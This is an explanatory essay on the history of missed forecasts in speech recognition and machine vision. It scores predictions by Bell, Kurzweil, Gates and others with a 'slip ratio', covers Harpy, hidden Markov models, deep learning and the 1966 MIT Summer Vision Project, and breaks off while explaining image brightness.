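# Why speech recognition, robotics and machine vision fell behind their announced schedules

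## What does it mean for an AI field to miss its schedule?

From the 1960s on, people in and around speech recognition, machine vision and robotics, three branches of artificial intelligence (AI), announced dates by which machines would take dictation, recognise what is in a camera image, or do manual jobs. Most of these forecasts had not come true by the announced date. How badly a forecast missed depends on which event counts as fulfilling it, and forecasters often did not specify this.

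Speech recognition converts spoken words into text or into commands that a machine carries out. Researchers score it by the word error rate, which is the number of words a program substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research problems, the computer scientist Jim Gray stated the goal that a computer should hear as well as a native speaker. Programs at the time got about 95% of words right if the speaker had trained them and used a good microphone.

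Machine vision is the use of computers to get useful information from camera images. Its tasks range from checking parts on a factory line to recognising any object in any scene. In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), Gray and his Microsoft colleague Gordon Bell, a computer designer, expected that computers able to see in real time would identify people under surveillance, map physical spaces and steer robots and other vehicles.

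Robotics is the building of machines that move and handle things under a program's control. Robots are easiest to build for a controlled setting, a place or task arranged so that they encounter only the variation their builders planned for, such as a factory station where every part arrives in the same position. A kitchen is not arranged this way. Bell and Gray wondered whether general-purpose robots would learn to use ordinary dishwashers, brooms and stoves, or whether manufacturers would make each appliance more capable instead. They guessed that specialised appliances would come before versatile robots.

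### Who announced the dates

Some dates came from research funders. In 1969 a report for the US Naval Supply Command used a Delphi panel, a group of experts who answer questionnaires in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Bell and Gray recount that the panel expected a computer to interpret simple spoken sentences by 1975, and some form of voice input and output to be in common use by 1978. Governments also set dates for whole programmes. Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers.

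Companies with a product to sell also made forecasts. Roger Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* includes a timeline of such statements from his four decades as a speech researcher. According to the timeline, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, predicted in December 2015 that computers would understand human speech perfectly in less than five years. The timeline also includes market analysts' forecasts, which usually give a percentage. In August 2015, for example, the firm Tractica forecast that speech recognition would reach 82% of mobile devices by 2020.

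Researchers often belonged to more than one group. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast the triumph of dictation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), part of which he dictated with software from his own company. He had founded the company in 1982 to build a voice-activated word processor.

Finally, surveys collected the views of many experts at once. Moore has polled speech researchers several times. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found no survey of AI as a whole earlier than one from 1972, which covered 67 British and American computer scientists.

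### Demonstration, product and wide use

A scientist forecasting a laboratory result and an analyst forecasting market share mean different events, even when both say that speech recognition "will arrive". The demonstration, the product and wide use therefore need separate dates. In a demonstration, a system works under conditions its builders chose. A product is on sale and works for ordinary customers. Wide use begins when most people who could use the technology do so.

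Speech recognition took decades to go from laboratory demonstrations to wide use. In 1952 Bell Laboratories had a machine, Audrey, that recognised digits spoken by a single voice. Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon system, could recognise 1,011 words by the end of a US Defense Department programme that ran from 1971 to 1976, according to the history in *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015). Dictation systems were on sale by 1990, according to Bell and Gray. The speech researcher Awni Hannun wrote in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) that most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010, but that in the following decade many came to use it daily, for voice searches, text messages and assistants such as Siri.

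The Naval Supply Command's panel was close on one date and far off on the other. Harpy came a year after the panel's 1975 date for interpreting simple sentences. If "common use" means what Hannun describes, the 1978 date was off by more than thirty years. The panel could get partial credit for 1978 because its forecast required only "some form" of voice input and output, and telephone services were already answering callers with synthetic speech in the mid-1970s. But people were not commonly talking to computers in 1978.

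Harry Olson, who led speech research at the electronics company RCA, made a forecast that came true even though his reason for it was badly wrong. In 1962, for a journal issue that looked fifty years ahead, he predicted machines that would type what they heard and others that would translate speech into another language. He wrote that there was "no doubt" companies would sell them, because all the significant steps had been taken. But IBM's Shoebox, the field's showpiece that year, understood 16 words. By 2012, dictation software had long been on sale, and companies also sold phone apps that translated speech between Spanish and English. Olson gave no year of his own, so it is hard to call him late.

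Two forecasts that Huang made weeks apart had different outcomes. In December 2015 he predicted perfect understanding of speech by December 2020. In January 2016 he said speech recognition would reach parity with humans within three years, but that understanding was "a different story". Microsoft announced parity in August 2017, well ahead of his date. Hannun, writing in August 2021, confirmed that machines had overtaken professional transcribers several years earlier on the two most studied benchmarks, but judged that people still understood speech better than machines in most settings. The benchmark result was a demonstration, whereas perfect understanding would have had to hold even in a noisy kitchen with three people talking.

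### Slip and slip ratio

Two numbers describe a late forecast. The slip is the number of years between the date announced for an event and the date it happened. The slip ratio compares the time the event took with the time the forecaster allowed, both counted from the day of the forecast:

slip ratio = (year it happened − year of forecast) ÷ (year announced − year of forecast)

Dividing the actual time by the forecast time gives 1 if the forecast was exact, 2 if the event took twice as long as forecast, and less than 1 if it came early. If the event hasn't happened yet, dividing the time elapsed so far by the forecast time gives a lower bound.

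Bell's forecast for speech research is a good example, partly because he had nothing to promote. In 1960, after a year in the field, he left to build computers because he judged that useful progress in speech was twenty years off. That pessimistic forecast implied a date of 1980, but in 1997 Bell and Gray wrote that progress had been slower than this "by almost a factor of two".

How well that phrase fits depends on the end point. If the dictation systems of 1990 count as useful progress, the event took 30 years instead of the 20 Bell had allowed, a slip of 10 years and a ratio of 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. If the end point is 1997, when Bell and Gray gave their judgement, it took 37 years, a slip of 17 years and a ratio of 37 ÷ 20 = 1.85.

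Either year is defensible. The earliest dictation programs made the speaker pause after each word, according to Scientific American, and a buyer in 1990 might have disputed the word "useful". *Is spoken language all-or-nothing?* (2016) dates publicly available dictation software only from 1997, when Dragon Naturally Speaking came out, and even then it sold only to niche groups who could not or would not type. A researcher might instead have called Harpy useful progress, which would give a ratio of 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 and make Bell too pessimistic. Counting to wide use in 2010 would give 2.5, but Bell never forecast wide use, so it would be unfair to score him on it. It is sensible to score the event the forecaster named and to give a range where the wording is loose.

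In 1975 Bell accurately predicted that a computer system then costing $1,000,000 would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He and Gray noticed that his forecasts of software milestones such as speech recognition had tended to be optimistic, while his hardware forecasts had usually been conservative.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 was that "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", meaning software that follows natural speech without pauses, though keyboards would survive. He also predicted that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers, which came true on benchmarks some years late. The forecast about text has still not come true. In January 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *These California companies want you to ditch your keyboard* described dictation as "gaining a toehold" among programmers and regular users, and said it was too early to tell whether the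 keyboard would become obsolete. By September, the reviewer in New Atlas' *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer* found the apps accurate enough for real work, but still placed the office without keyboards in the future. Neither article measures how much text is dictated, so this evidence is indirect, but they would hardly present people who talk to their laptops as early adopters if most text already began as speech.

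Kurzweil allowed ten years and 27 have passed, so the ratio of elapsed to allotted time is at least 2.7. He wrote the book in the mid to late 1990s, but counting from 1997 changes the ratio only modestly, to 29 ÷ 12, or about 2.4. He has since said that his dates stood for decades rather than single years, but the decade that began in 2009 is over as well. Orianna Royle, in *Gen Alpha won’t write emails when they join the workforce in 2030*, reported a prediction by researchers at the London School of Economics that voice notes will make the keyboard practically obsolete by 2030. If they are right, Kurzweil's final ratio will be about 3.1.

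| Forecast | Made | Date announced | End point | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel: computer interprets simple spoken sentences | 1969 | 1975 | Harpy, 1976 | 1 year | 1.2 |
| Delphi panel: voice input and output in common use | 1969 | 1978 | about 2010 | about 32 years | about 4.6 |
| Bell: useful progress in speech | 1960 | 1980 | dictation systems on sale, 1990 | 10 years | 1.5 |
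| Bell: useful progress in speech | 1960 | 1980 | Bell and Gray's verdict, 1997 | 17 years | 1.85 |
| Kurzweil: most text created by speech | 1999 | 2009 | pending in 2026 | at least 17 years | at least 2.7 |

Bell's forecast (on the later end point) and Kurzweil's have both slipped 17 years so far, but Kurzweil's ratio is worse because he allowed half as much time as Bell. But the ratio exaggerates delays on very short forecasts, so a product promised in one year and delivered in three scores worse than Kurzweil's forecast does today.

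### Why the record needs care

Forecasters tend to grade their own predictions generously. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil grades his dictation forecast for 2009 "Partially correct", although he concedes that speech did not account for the majority of text. He argued that good dictation had reached phones in December 2009 and would spread. He counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or "essentially correct", a category for those he expected to come true within a year or two. A forecast can thus get credit for an earlier event, such as software going on sale, instead of the one he predicted. IEEE Spectrum, which examined a version of his tally with 108 predictions, called scoring them "a difficult and contentious exercise".

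Hostile accounts also distort the record, and some of the most quoted failed predictions in AI look different when traced to their source. Muehlhauser read many of the early predictions in their original context. The most extravagant comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. In it, Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and called the quotation made up in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, one of the Stanford researchers, said that Darrach described seeing the robot roam the corridors when the team had demonstrated nothing for him. The article also misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing Ronald.

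Entering that quotation in a table of slip ratios, with the event treated as still pending, gives a ratio of at least 7 even on the eight-year figure. It would be the worst entry in the table, and it would rest on a sentence Minsky denied saying. He was not a sceptic, though. In 1967 he had written, under his own name, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

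Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People quote this against him but usually leave out the rest of the passage, which is about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. As a forecast of who would be doing what in 1980, this is much more modest than the famous clause, and it was about right on manual work. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. But Simon still claimed that machines would be technically capable of any human work by 1980, and they were not.

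The record is also distorted because most early AI publications gave no timetable. Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason than enthusiasts to publish one, and the 1972 survey supports him. Of the computer scientists who answered, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50. Some forecasters protected themselves by giving wide ranges. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, reportedly said in 1978 that domestic robots were five to 500 years away, so his forecast cannot be missed before 2478.

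Forecasts of general intelligence, such as Minsky's, should be counted separately from dated promises about speech, vision or robots, because they name no event that a customer or funder could check. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Neither forecast named a product or test by which it could be judged. Muehlhauser's sources agree that most AI researchers had grown wary of predicting human-level machines by the mid-1970s, and the collection he examined contains only three individual forecasts of that kind from 1971 to 1992. In the 1980s, meanwhile, hundreds of companies were selling or building vision systems, robots and expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem). Most of that decade's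 promises were about products like these, and buyers could find out whether they worked.

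## Why did dictation by machine take so much longer than promised?

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. The field had achieved little by then. Two years earlier *Science News* had described a promising new IBM device that recognised the words one to nine. Pierce doubted that anyone would build a general-purpose speech recogniser for some time, and he expected very little from special-purpose ones.

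Pierce reasoned from how people listen. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, though both hear the same sound. Pierce concluded that listeners get only a small part of what they hear from the sound itself and guess the rest from memory. A machine that could write down whatever anyone said would therefore need roughly a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also called speech recognition research a deception and a waste of money, and his employer, Bell Laboratories, stopped doing it. According to Furui (古井, 2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Bell resumed the research only some years later, after Fumitada Itakura arrived on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

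Pierce gave no date, so there is no delay to calculate. He was right that sound alone is not enough to recognize speech, but dictation turned out to need much less intelligence than he thought.

### ARPA's targets and Harpy

Pierce had also told his colleagues to think harder about their goals. In 1971 a study group for the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) set some unusually specific ones. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, the group first considered a system that would handle 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. It decided that three years was not enough and settled for 1,000 words over a good microphone by 1976. ARPA then funded several teams for five years.

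The table compares the final targets with the results of two systems, Harpy from Carnegie Mellon University and HWIM from the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). The figures come from *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* by Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, and *Report of the ACL 1977 Annual Meeting Panel on Speech Understanding* by Petrick (1977), who wrote up a discussion among the teams. Semantic error is the share of requests whose meaning the system got wrong, whether or not it recognized the individual words correctly.

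| | Target (1971) | Harpy (1976) | HWIM (1976) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | many, cooperative | 3 men, 2 women | 3 men |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words | 1,097 words |
| Grammar | highly artificial | about 10 possible next words | about 196 possible next words |
| Semantic error | under 10% | 5% | 57% |
| Computing per second of speech | about 300 million instructions | 28 million | about 470 million |

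Harpy met the targets and beat some of them. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget, and its slip ratio is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. But nobody could use Harpy for ordinary work, mostly because of its grammar.

Before processing any speech, Harpy compiled every sentence its grammar allowed, with the pronunciations of each word, into one large network in which each path was a permitted sentence. As the sound came in, it followed only the few paths that matched best so far and dropped the others, as Bruce Lowerre explains in his 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*. This worked because there were relatively few paths. If about 9.5 words can follow each word, a six-word sentence has roughly 750,000 possible forms. If 196 can, as in HWIM, it has about 57 trillion. Harpy avoided this growth, known as a combinatorial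 explosion, by ruling out nearly everything a person might say. The test speakers read out sentences that already fitted the grammar. Adding new words meant compiling the network again, which took a lot of computing.

Harpy was also slow and costly. It needed 28 million instructions to process each second of speech, so a computer like BBN's, which ran 0.35 million instructions a second, would have taken 80 seconds. Reddy put the cost at $5 a sentence, for a system that looked up abstracts of AI papers. BBN's system, HWIM, took on a more realistic problem and needed about 40 minutes for an average sentence, so the team could test only ten sentences a night.

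When someone in the 1977 audience asked why Carnegie Mellon had done so much better than the rest, the panellists' reasons included a simpler subject, a much cruder grammar and faster code. They also said that Carnegie Mellon had "no real theory" and had added a dictionary entry whenever it needed one. Dennis Klatt of MIT, who had sat on the study group, published a review of the programme the same year. In a passage that Moore quotes, Klatt complained that the best system three million dollars had bought was "a one-man-year Ph.D. thesis". This is a little unfair, since Lowerre chose Harpy's design by measuring what had worked in two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, but Klatt was right that the money had not produced a general method.

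ARPA did not renew the programme. Nobody on the panel knew of a current government contract for speech recognition. Don Walker, whose group at the Stanford Research Institute had taken part, complained that ARPA had brought teams together, educated them and then disbanded them.

### Counting the errors

Because every word matters in dictation, researchers measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words. Semantic error is a suitable measure for a machine that answers questions.

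Suppose someone says the ten words "please send the signed lease to our office by noon" and the program types "please send the sign at least to office by noon". It has substituted "sign" for "signed" and "least" for "lease", inserted "at" and deleted "our". That makes four errors in ten words, a word error rate of 40%. Each error counts the same, although losing "lease" ruins the message and losing "our" does little harm. Because insertions count too, a very bad recogniser can have an error rate above 100%.

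An error rate means little unless one knows the test. Harpy's error rate was 3%, lower than any dictation product achieved for many years afterwards, because it had only about ten words to choose from at each point. An office worker who dictates a letter at that rate has to find and fix three words in every hundred. At the 5 to 20% typical of the first dictation products, correcting the text can take longer than typing it.

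### What each step towards ordinary speech cost

The difficulty of recognising speech depends on whether the speaker pauses between words, who is speaking, how many words are in the program's vocabulary, how freely the speaker may combine them, and how quiet the room is.

The first dictation systems required pauses because a silence shows where one word ends and the next begins. Without pauses, a word might start at any moment, so the program has to consider every possibility. People also run their words together, so the end of one word sounds different depending on what follows. Bill Woods of BBN told the 1977 panel that when a program matched words on sound alone, accidental matches outnumbered correct ones. At the end of 1989 IBM had one system for separated words that kept pace with the speaker and another for continuous speech that ran 50 to 100 times slower. The continuous system needed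 more than an hour on a large mainframe to analyse one minute of speech, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Voice-Recognition Systems Boom*.

Harpy made more errors when its sound patterns were not matched to the speaker, even on a vocabulary as small as the spoken digits. With matched patterns, it got 2% of the digits wrong. With a single set of patterns for everyone, the error rate was 7% across 20 people, ten of them new to the system, and it rose to 11% over the telephone. If the errors are independent, the chance of transcribing a ten-digit phone number correctly is 82%, 48% and 31% respectively.

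Vocabulary size matters less than it seems to. A larger vocabulary has more words that sound alike and needs more memory, but HWIM did not do much worse with 1,097 words (41% of sentences correct) than with 409 (48%). IBM's researchers considered vocabulary size "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty and preferred to measure how many words could plausibly come next.

Harpy's task was easier mainly because its grammar was simple. Hearsay-II, its sister system at Carnegie Mellon, used the same 1,011 words and got 16% of sentences wrong with Harpy's grammar, but 42% wrong with a more complex one. People who dictate follow no fixed grammar, and they use names, fragments and corrections.

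Noise mixes with the voice, so the program's measurements no longer resemble the ones it learned from. Another twenty years of work had not solved this problem. Price (1998) found in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* that recognisers did reasonably well for careful speakers in fairly quiet places, but that even a little noise could severely degrade their performance.

Harpy accepted speech without pauses between words but kept the other four restrictions fairly tight. The dictation products of about 1990 allowed a large vocabulary and free wording but required a pause after every word. A machine that anyone could use at an ordinary desk had to work without any of the restrictions, and removing each one made the others harder to remove.

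### Probabilities in place of rules

The method that made this possible had a forerunner inside the ARPA programme, a system called Dragon that James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. Dragon used probabilities throughout to recognise speech. It got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for the older Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped its probabilities, while Frederick Jelinek's speech group at IBM, which worked outside the programme, based its whole approach on probabilities.

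The idea is to find the sequence of words W that most probably lies behind a recorded sound A. By Bayes' rule, this is the sequence that makes the following product largest:

P(W) × P(A | W)

P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words, and P(A | W) is the probability that those words would produce that sound.

An n-gram language model estimates P(W) by counting how often each word follows the one or two words before it. "Through" and "threw" sound identical, so after "she went" the program can't choose between them by sound. Suppose that in a large collection of text "went" occurs 10,000 times, followed 300 times by "through" and once by "threw". The model gives the two words probabilities of 0.03 and 0.0001, and the program types "through".

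A hidden Markov model estimates P(A | W) by representing each speech sound as a short chain of states. Every hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and each state has its own probabilities of producing the possible sound measurements. Because the model can stay in a state for more or less time, it can match a word spoken slowly or quickly. The states are "hidden" because the program has only the measurements and must work out which path through the states most probably produced them.

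The training procedure sets these probabilities automatically. It starts from rough values, works out which states probably produced each stretch of recorded speech, re-estimates the probabilities accordingly, and repeats. Researchers could try to improve a statistical system by collecting more recordings and text, whereas correcting a mistake in a rule-based system required somebody to think of a better rule. According to Moore, Jelinek joked in 1985 that his system improved every time he fired a linguist.

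This partly answered Pierce, because counting pairs of words is a crude form of the guesswork he had described and requires no understanding. Yet *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Laboratories, still described transcription as "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message. Kai-Fu Lee of Carnegie Mellon had already demonstrated SPHINX live in June 1988. The system used hidden Markov models to recognise continuous speech from people it had not been trained on.

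With the counting approach, the program must guess the probabilities of most word sequences from scarce evidence. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible pairs and 8 trillion possible triples, and most of these never occur in any collection of text. A model that looks back only two words also cannot use the topic of the conversation, which was Pierce's point about the train.

### Dictation goes on sale

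Ray Kurzweil's company was preparing its voice-activated word processor, the VoiceWriter, for sale in 1986 at an expected price of $24,000. A forecast at the time predicted that the market would grow from under $100 million to $2 billion by 1990. Kurzweil's strong rivals included IBM, which had a prototype with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Time's *Can We Talk?* reported that he hoped the VoiceWriter would be his first big commercial success, but admitted that he would have to cut prices. His existing products were selling slowly because few people could afford them.

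The market did not reach $2 billion by 1990, and estimates from the early 2000s were still far below that. Moore's timeline includes an estimate by the analysts Frost & Sullivan that the voice recognition market was worth $107 million in 2002. Another firm, the Kelsey Group, estimated that a wider category, which included speech synthesis, was worth $505 million in 2001. The forecast allowed four years, and sixteen had passed by 2002, so its slip ratio is at least 4.

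Forecasts about the technology itself were less far off. The US Defense Department returned to speech recognition in its 1983 Strategic Computing plan. Around 1988 the US National Academies wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that speaker-independent systems for continuous speech were "at least 3 to 5 years away" and acknowledged that the problem had proved harder than expected.

By the end of 1989 dictation systems were on sale for $10,000 to $15,000. Dragon Systems, the company Baker had founded with his wife Janet, sold one that recognised 30,000 words. Users had to pause between words and could manage about 15 words a minute on first use. The computer's first choice was right 80 to 95% of the time. The customers had strong reasons to put up with this. A Defense Department programmer who could use only one finger could dictate a letter much faster than he could type it. Radiologists already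 dictated their reports, used a limited set of words, and sometimes waited a week for a typist. Kurzweil's company had 137 medical systems in use.

Researchers told The Christian Science Monitor in December 1989 that in three to five years desktop computers would be powerful enough to recognize continuous speech from any speaker, with a practically unlimited vocabulary. Dragon announced NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation, in April 1997, and IBM shipped its competitor ViaVoice that August for $99 with a headset. Continuous dictation therefore took about eight years instead of three to five, a slip ratio of 1.6 to 2.7. These figures understate the delay, because the forecast was for any speaker and NaturallySpeaking needed 18 minutes of training on each new user's voice. IBM cut the equivalent step to two sentences in 1998. The first continuous dictation product that ordinary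 customers could buy came nine years after Lee demonstrated SPHINX.

Kurzweil blamed the wait on hardware, since personal computers became fast enough for fully continuous speech only in the late 1990s. That may partly explain when the product appeared, but it can't explain why most computer owners still typed after dictation software became cheap. Time had blamed high prices for weak demand, but prices soon collapsed. In 1996 Kurzweil's company was offering a 12,000-word program for $49.95, and in January 1997 a British computer magazine gave the company's software away on the front cover. By 1999 a London shop was selling Dragon's older program for £9.99.

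In October 2004, a study in a rehabilitation journal found that a typical user entered about 16 words a minute by voice, with individual speeds ranging from 3 to 32. First-time users had managed 15 in 1989, including pauses, though the comparison is rough because the two groups were probably quite different. IBM had advertised ViaVoice as taking up to 140 words a minute. The gap came largely from the time users spent finding and correcting errors.

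The industry also had bad luck with its owners. The Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie bought Kurzweil's firm in 1997 and Dragon Systems in 2000, paying $587 million in its own stock for Dragon. Lernout & Hauspie went bankrupt in October 2001 after an accounting scandal.

On 1 October 1997, when continuous dictation had just reached the shops, Bill Gates predicted that within ten years the industry would have "perfected speech recognition and speech output well enough" for both to become a standard part of the interface, alongside keyboard and mouse (quoted in Schreiber, *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition*). In 2005 he said Microsoft was still always thinking about when speech recognition would be good enough for everybody. On phones, the forecast came true around 2011, when Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone. That took 14 years instead of 10, a ratio of 1.4. On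 the office computer, a fair end point might be June 2017, when Microsoft released a dictation add-in for its Office programs, which gives a ratio of 2. Gates did better in March 2004, when he forecast that speech would be in every device within ten years, as by 2014 it was at least in nearly every new smartphone.

### Deep learning and human parity

By the early 2000s, error rates were falling more slowly. At the 2003 Eurospeech conference in Geneva, Moore noted a consensus that the current methods were nearing their limits, companies were running out of money, and researchers were moving back to universities and large corporations. DARPA cancelled its speech programme EARS in March 2005, halfway through a five-year term. Moore measured progress by finding the level of background noise at which a human listener would do as badly as the machine. On that scale, he estimated that recognisers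 improved by only 0.2 decibels a year overall.

Some researchers had expected the delay. Two papers at a 1995 meeting argued that machines were only about ten times as error-prone as people and that small improvements would close the gap. But Levinson (1995), introducing the session in *Speech recognition technology*, thought machines were much further from human performance and that closing the gap would take a revolution in thinking.

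Deep learning closed the gap on the standard tests. It uses neural networks, which are programs with many layers of simple units whose connections are adjusted during training. At first, systems kept the hidden Markov models and used a network only to score how well each slice of sound fitted each state. The older scoring method made simple assumptions about what the measurements for a state would look like, whereas a network could take in several neighbouring slices at once and learn which features mattered. In 2011 this change cut the word error rate on a standard test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

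Baidu's Deep Speech, announced in December 2014, dropped the hidden Markov model and used a single network to convert sound into letters. Google reported in July 2015 that networks with a memory for earlier sounds had cut transcription errors in its voicemail service by 49%. Hannun credits the decade's progress to large transcribed data sets, faster graphics processors and better algorithms. Later systems also learned from untranscribed recordings by predicting the next fraction of a second of audio.

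Levinson was largely right about the distance, but the incrementalists were partly right, because the new systems still learned probabilities from examples, as Jelinek's had.

The telephone test, called Switchboard, is a set of calls between American strangers on assigned topics, recorded in the early 1990s. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had a word error rate of 5.9% on these calls, the same as the professional transcribers it had tested on them. It also reported that both had error rates of about 11% on CallHome, a set of looser conversations between friends and relatives.

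IBM then measured human transcribers itself and got lower error rates: 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Hannun notes that the 6.8% came from the best of three transcribers, whose results differed by nearly two percentage points. The standard of comparison therefore depended on whom the company hired and how carefully they worked. In August 2017 Microsoft claimed parity for the second time, based on a new Switchboard result of 5.1%, which equalled IBM's lower human figure. People were still well ahead on CallHome by IBM's figure.

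The claim was accurate for what Microsoft had measured, but the test conditions made the task easier for machines. Each caller was recorded separately, so the program never had to separate overlapping voices, and the companies had trained their systems on many similar calls. Xuedong Huang of Microsoft said in the 2017 announcement that noisy places, distant microphones, accents and languages with few recordings were still unsolved problems. The test also did not measure whether a system got the important words right, such as personal names. In one experiment that Hannun cites, a recogniser found only 2.4% of the names in spoken commands such as "call" followed by a name, but 73.5% once it had the user's contact list.

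### Speech recognition in 2026

Transcribing clear English read aloud is a solved problem. By 2025 the best openly available models made fewer than two errors per hundred words on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. On recordings of real business meetings, the same models made around ten errors per hundred words, because people interrupt each other, trail off and use company jargon. Recording with a single microphone across the room raises the error rate further. Newer models keep arriving, so the best systems in late 2026 make at most this many errors.

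Accents have been a persistent weakness. In 2020 researchers at Stanford tested the recognisers of five large American companies on interviews and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, probably because the companies had trained on too few recordings of Black speakers. Developers have since trained on much more varied audio, and OpenAI built its 2022 Whisper model from 680,000 hours of recordings from the web. This has helped, but recognisers still make more errors with speakers whose accent or language is scarce in the training data than with newsreaders.

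Some recent recognisers combine a network for sound with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. This comes close to what Pierce asked for in 1969, because the language model supplies much of what a native speaker knows about how sentences usually go and what people tend to talk about. It can also use the whole conversation as context, whereas an n-gram model used only two words.

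Accuracy is therefore no longer the main reason people type. Speed isn't either, since a 2016 Stanford experiment found that people entered text on a phone about three times as fast by voice as by typing. Yet in 2026 most people still don't regularly dictate at a computer.

Part of the explanation is social. In a 2016 survey, only 3% of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public. Writing is also slower than talking, whatever machine is used. Kurzweil could dictate his 1999 book at about a hundred words a minute, but he wrote it more slowly than that because he kept changing his mind.

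Machine transcription has succeeded more easily with speech that would happen anyway, because nobody has to change how they work. Machines now commonly produce video captions and meeting transcripts. Hannun forecast in 2021 that automatic systems would do 99% of transcription services by 2030, while people checked the results and handled the hardest recordings.

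## Why did machine vision take so much longer than planned?

MIT's artificial intelligence group spent the summer of 1966 trying to build part of a machine that could see. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped lead the group, set out the plan on 7 July in a memo, *The Summer Vision Project* (1966). A camera would feed a picture into a computer, and programs would divide it into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". Other programs would describe the shape and surface of each region and name the objects by matching them against a list.

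In July the programs had to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a single colour or texture on each face and a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, against busier backgrounds, and then to tools and cups.

Papert's memo called for "a significant part of a visual system" and set no date for the final goal of naming objects in general. Later accounts often exaggerate the plan. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) describes it as an attempt "to solve most open problems in computer vision", and some retellings say MIT gave the whole job to one undergraduate. Papert assigned the work to eleven people by name. One of them, Gerald Sussman, was an undergraduate who coordinated the meetings, which may be where the story of a single student comes from.

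The popular version is right that the project missed its schedule. At the end of August 1966, the group had no program that could name cups and tools against ordinary backgrounds. Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* still gave the Vision Project its own chapter in December 1970. Programs that could name a wide range of everyday objects in ordinary photographs arrived around 2012, about 46 years late. The slip ratio is around 300 because the plan lasted only eight weeks. But the memo was an internal work plan, so counting it as a promise is a little harsh.

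### Blocks world

For several years researchers mostly worked in what they called the blocks world, a simplified setting of plain solid shapes, usually with flat faces, on a bare surface. Lawrence Roberts had shown at MIT in 1963 that a program could find the edges of such solids in a photograph and work out their three-dimensional shape.

The best blocks-world programs reasoned about corners. In a line drawing of flat-faced solids, a line can be a convex edge, like the outer edge of a box, or a concave one, like the join between a box and the floor. It can also be a boundary where a nearer surface hides what is behind it. The nearer surface may lie on either side, so each line has four possible labels. In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes, working separately, listed which labels can meet at a corner. The usual types of corner have 208 conceivable combinations, but only 18 can occur if every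 corner joins exactly three faces. A program could therefore try the possible labels at each corner and discard those that disagreed with the neighbouring corners, which often left only one interpretation of the whole drawing.

By 1970 an MIT system could view a structure of blocks through a camera and use a robot arm to build a copy from spare blocks. After this achievement, it was reasonable to think that richer scenes would need more work of the same kind.

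But the reasoning needed a clean drawing to start from. In a photograph of a kitchen table, the wood grain, the printing on a packet and the edges of shadows all produce lines, while the edge of a white cup can vanish against a white wall. One missing line can make a possible corner look impossible. A towel or a bunch of parsley has no corners where three flat faces meet, so the 18 combinations don't apply. As with Harpy's grammar, the program worked because its builders had ruled out nearly everything else it might have had to handle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success on a simplified task like this is a first step on a continuous path to the full task.

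### One object, endless images

A camera gives a computer a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, or three for a colour picture. Brightness depends on how much light falls on a surface, how much of it the surface reflects and the angle between them. Black paper reflects perhaps 5% of the light that reaches it, and white paper about 90%. Black paper in full sun, at 100,000 lux, therefore reflects 5,000 units of light, while white paper in a room lit at 500 lux reflects 450. The black paper is about eleven times as bright as the white paper, so a program that judges colour from brightness alone gets both wrong.

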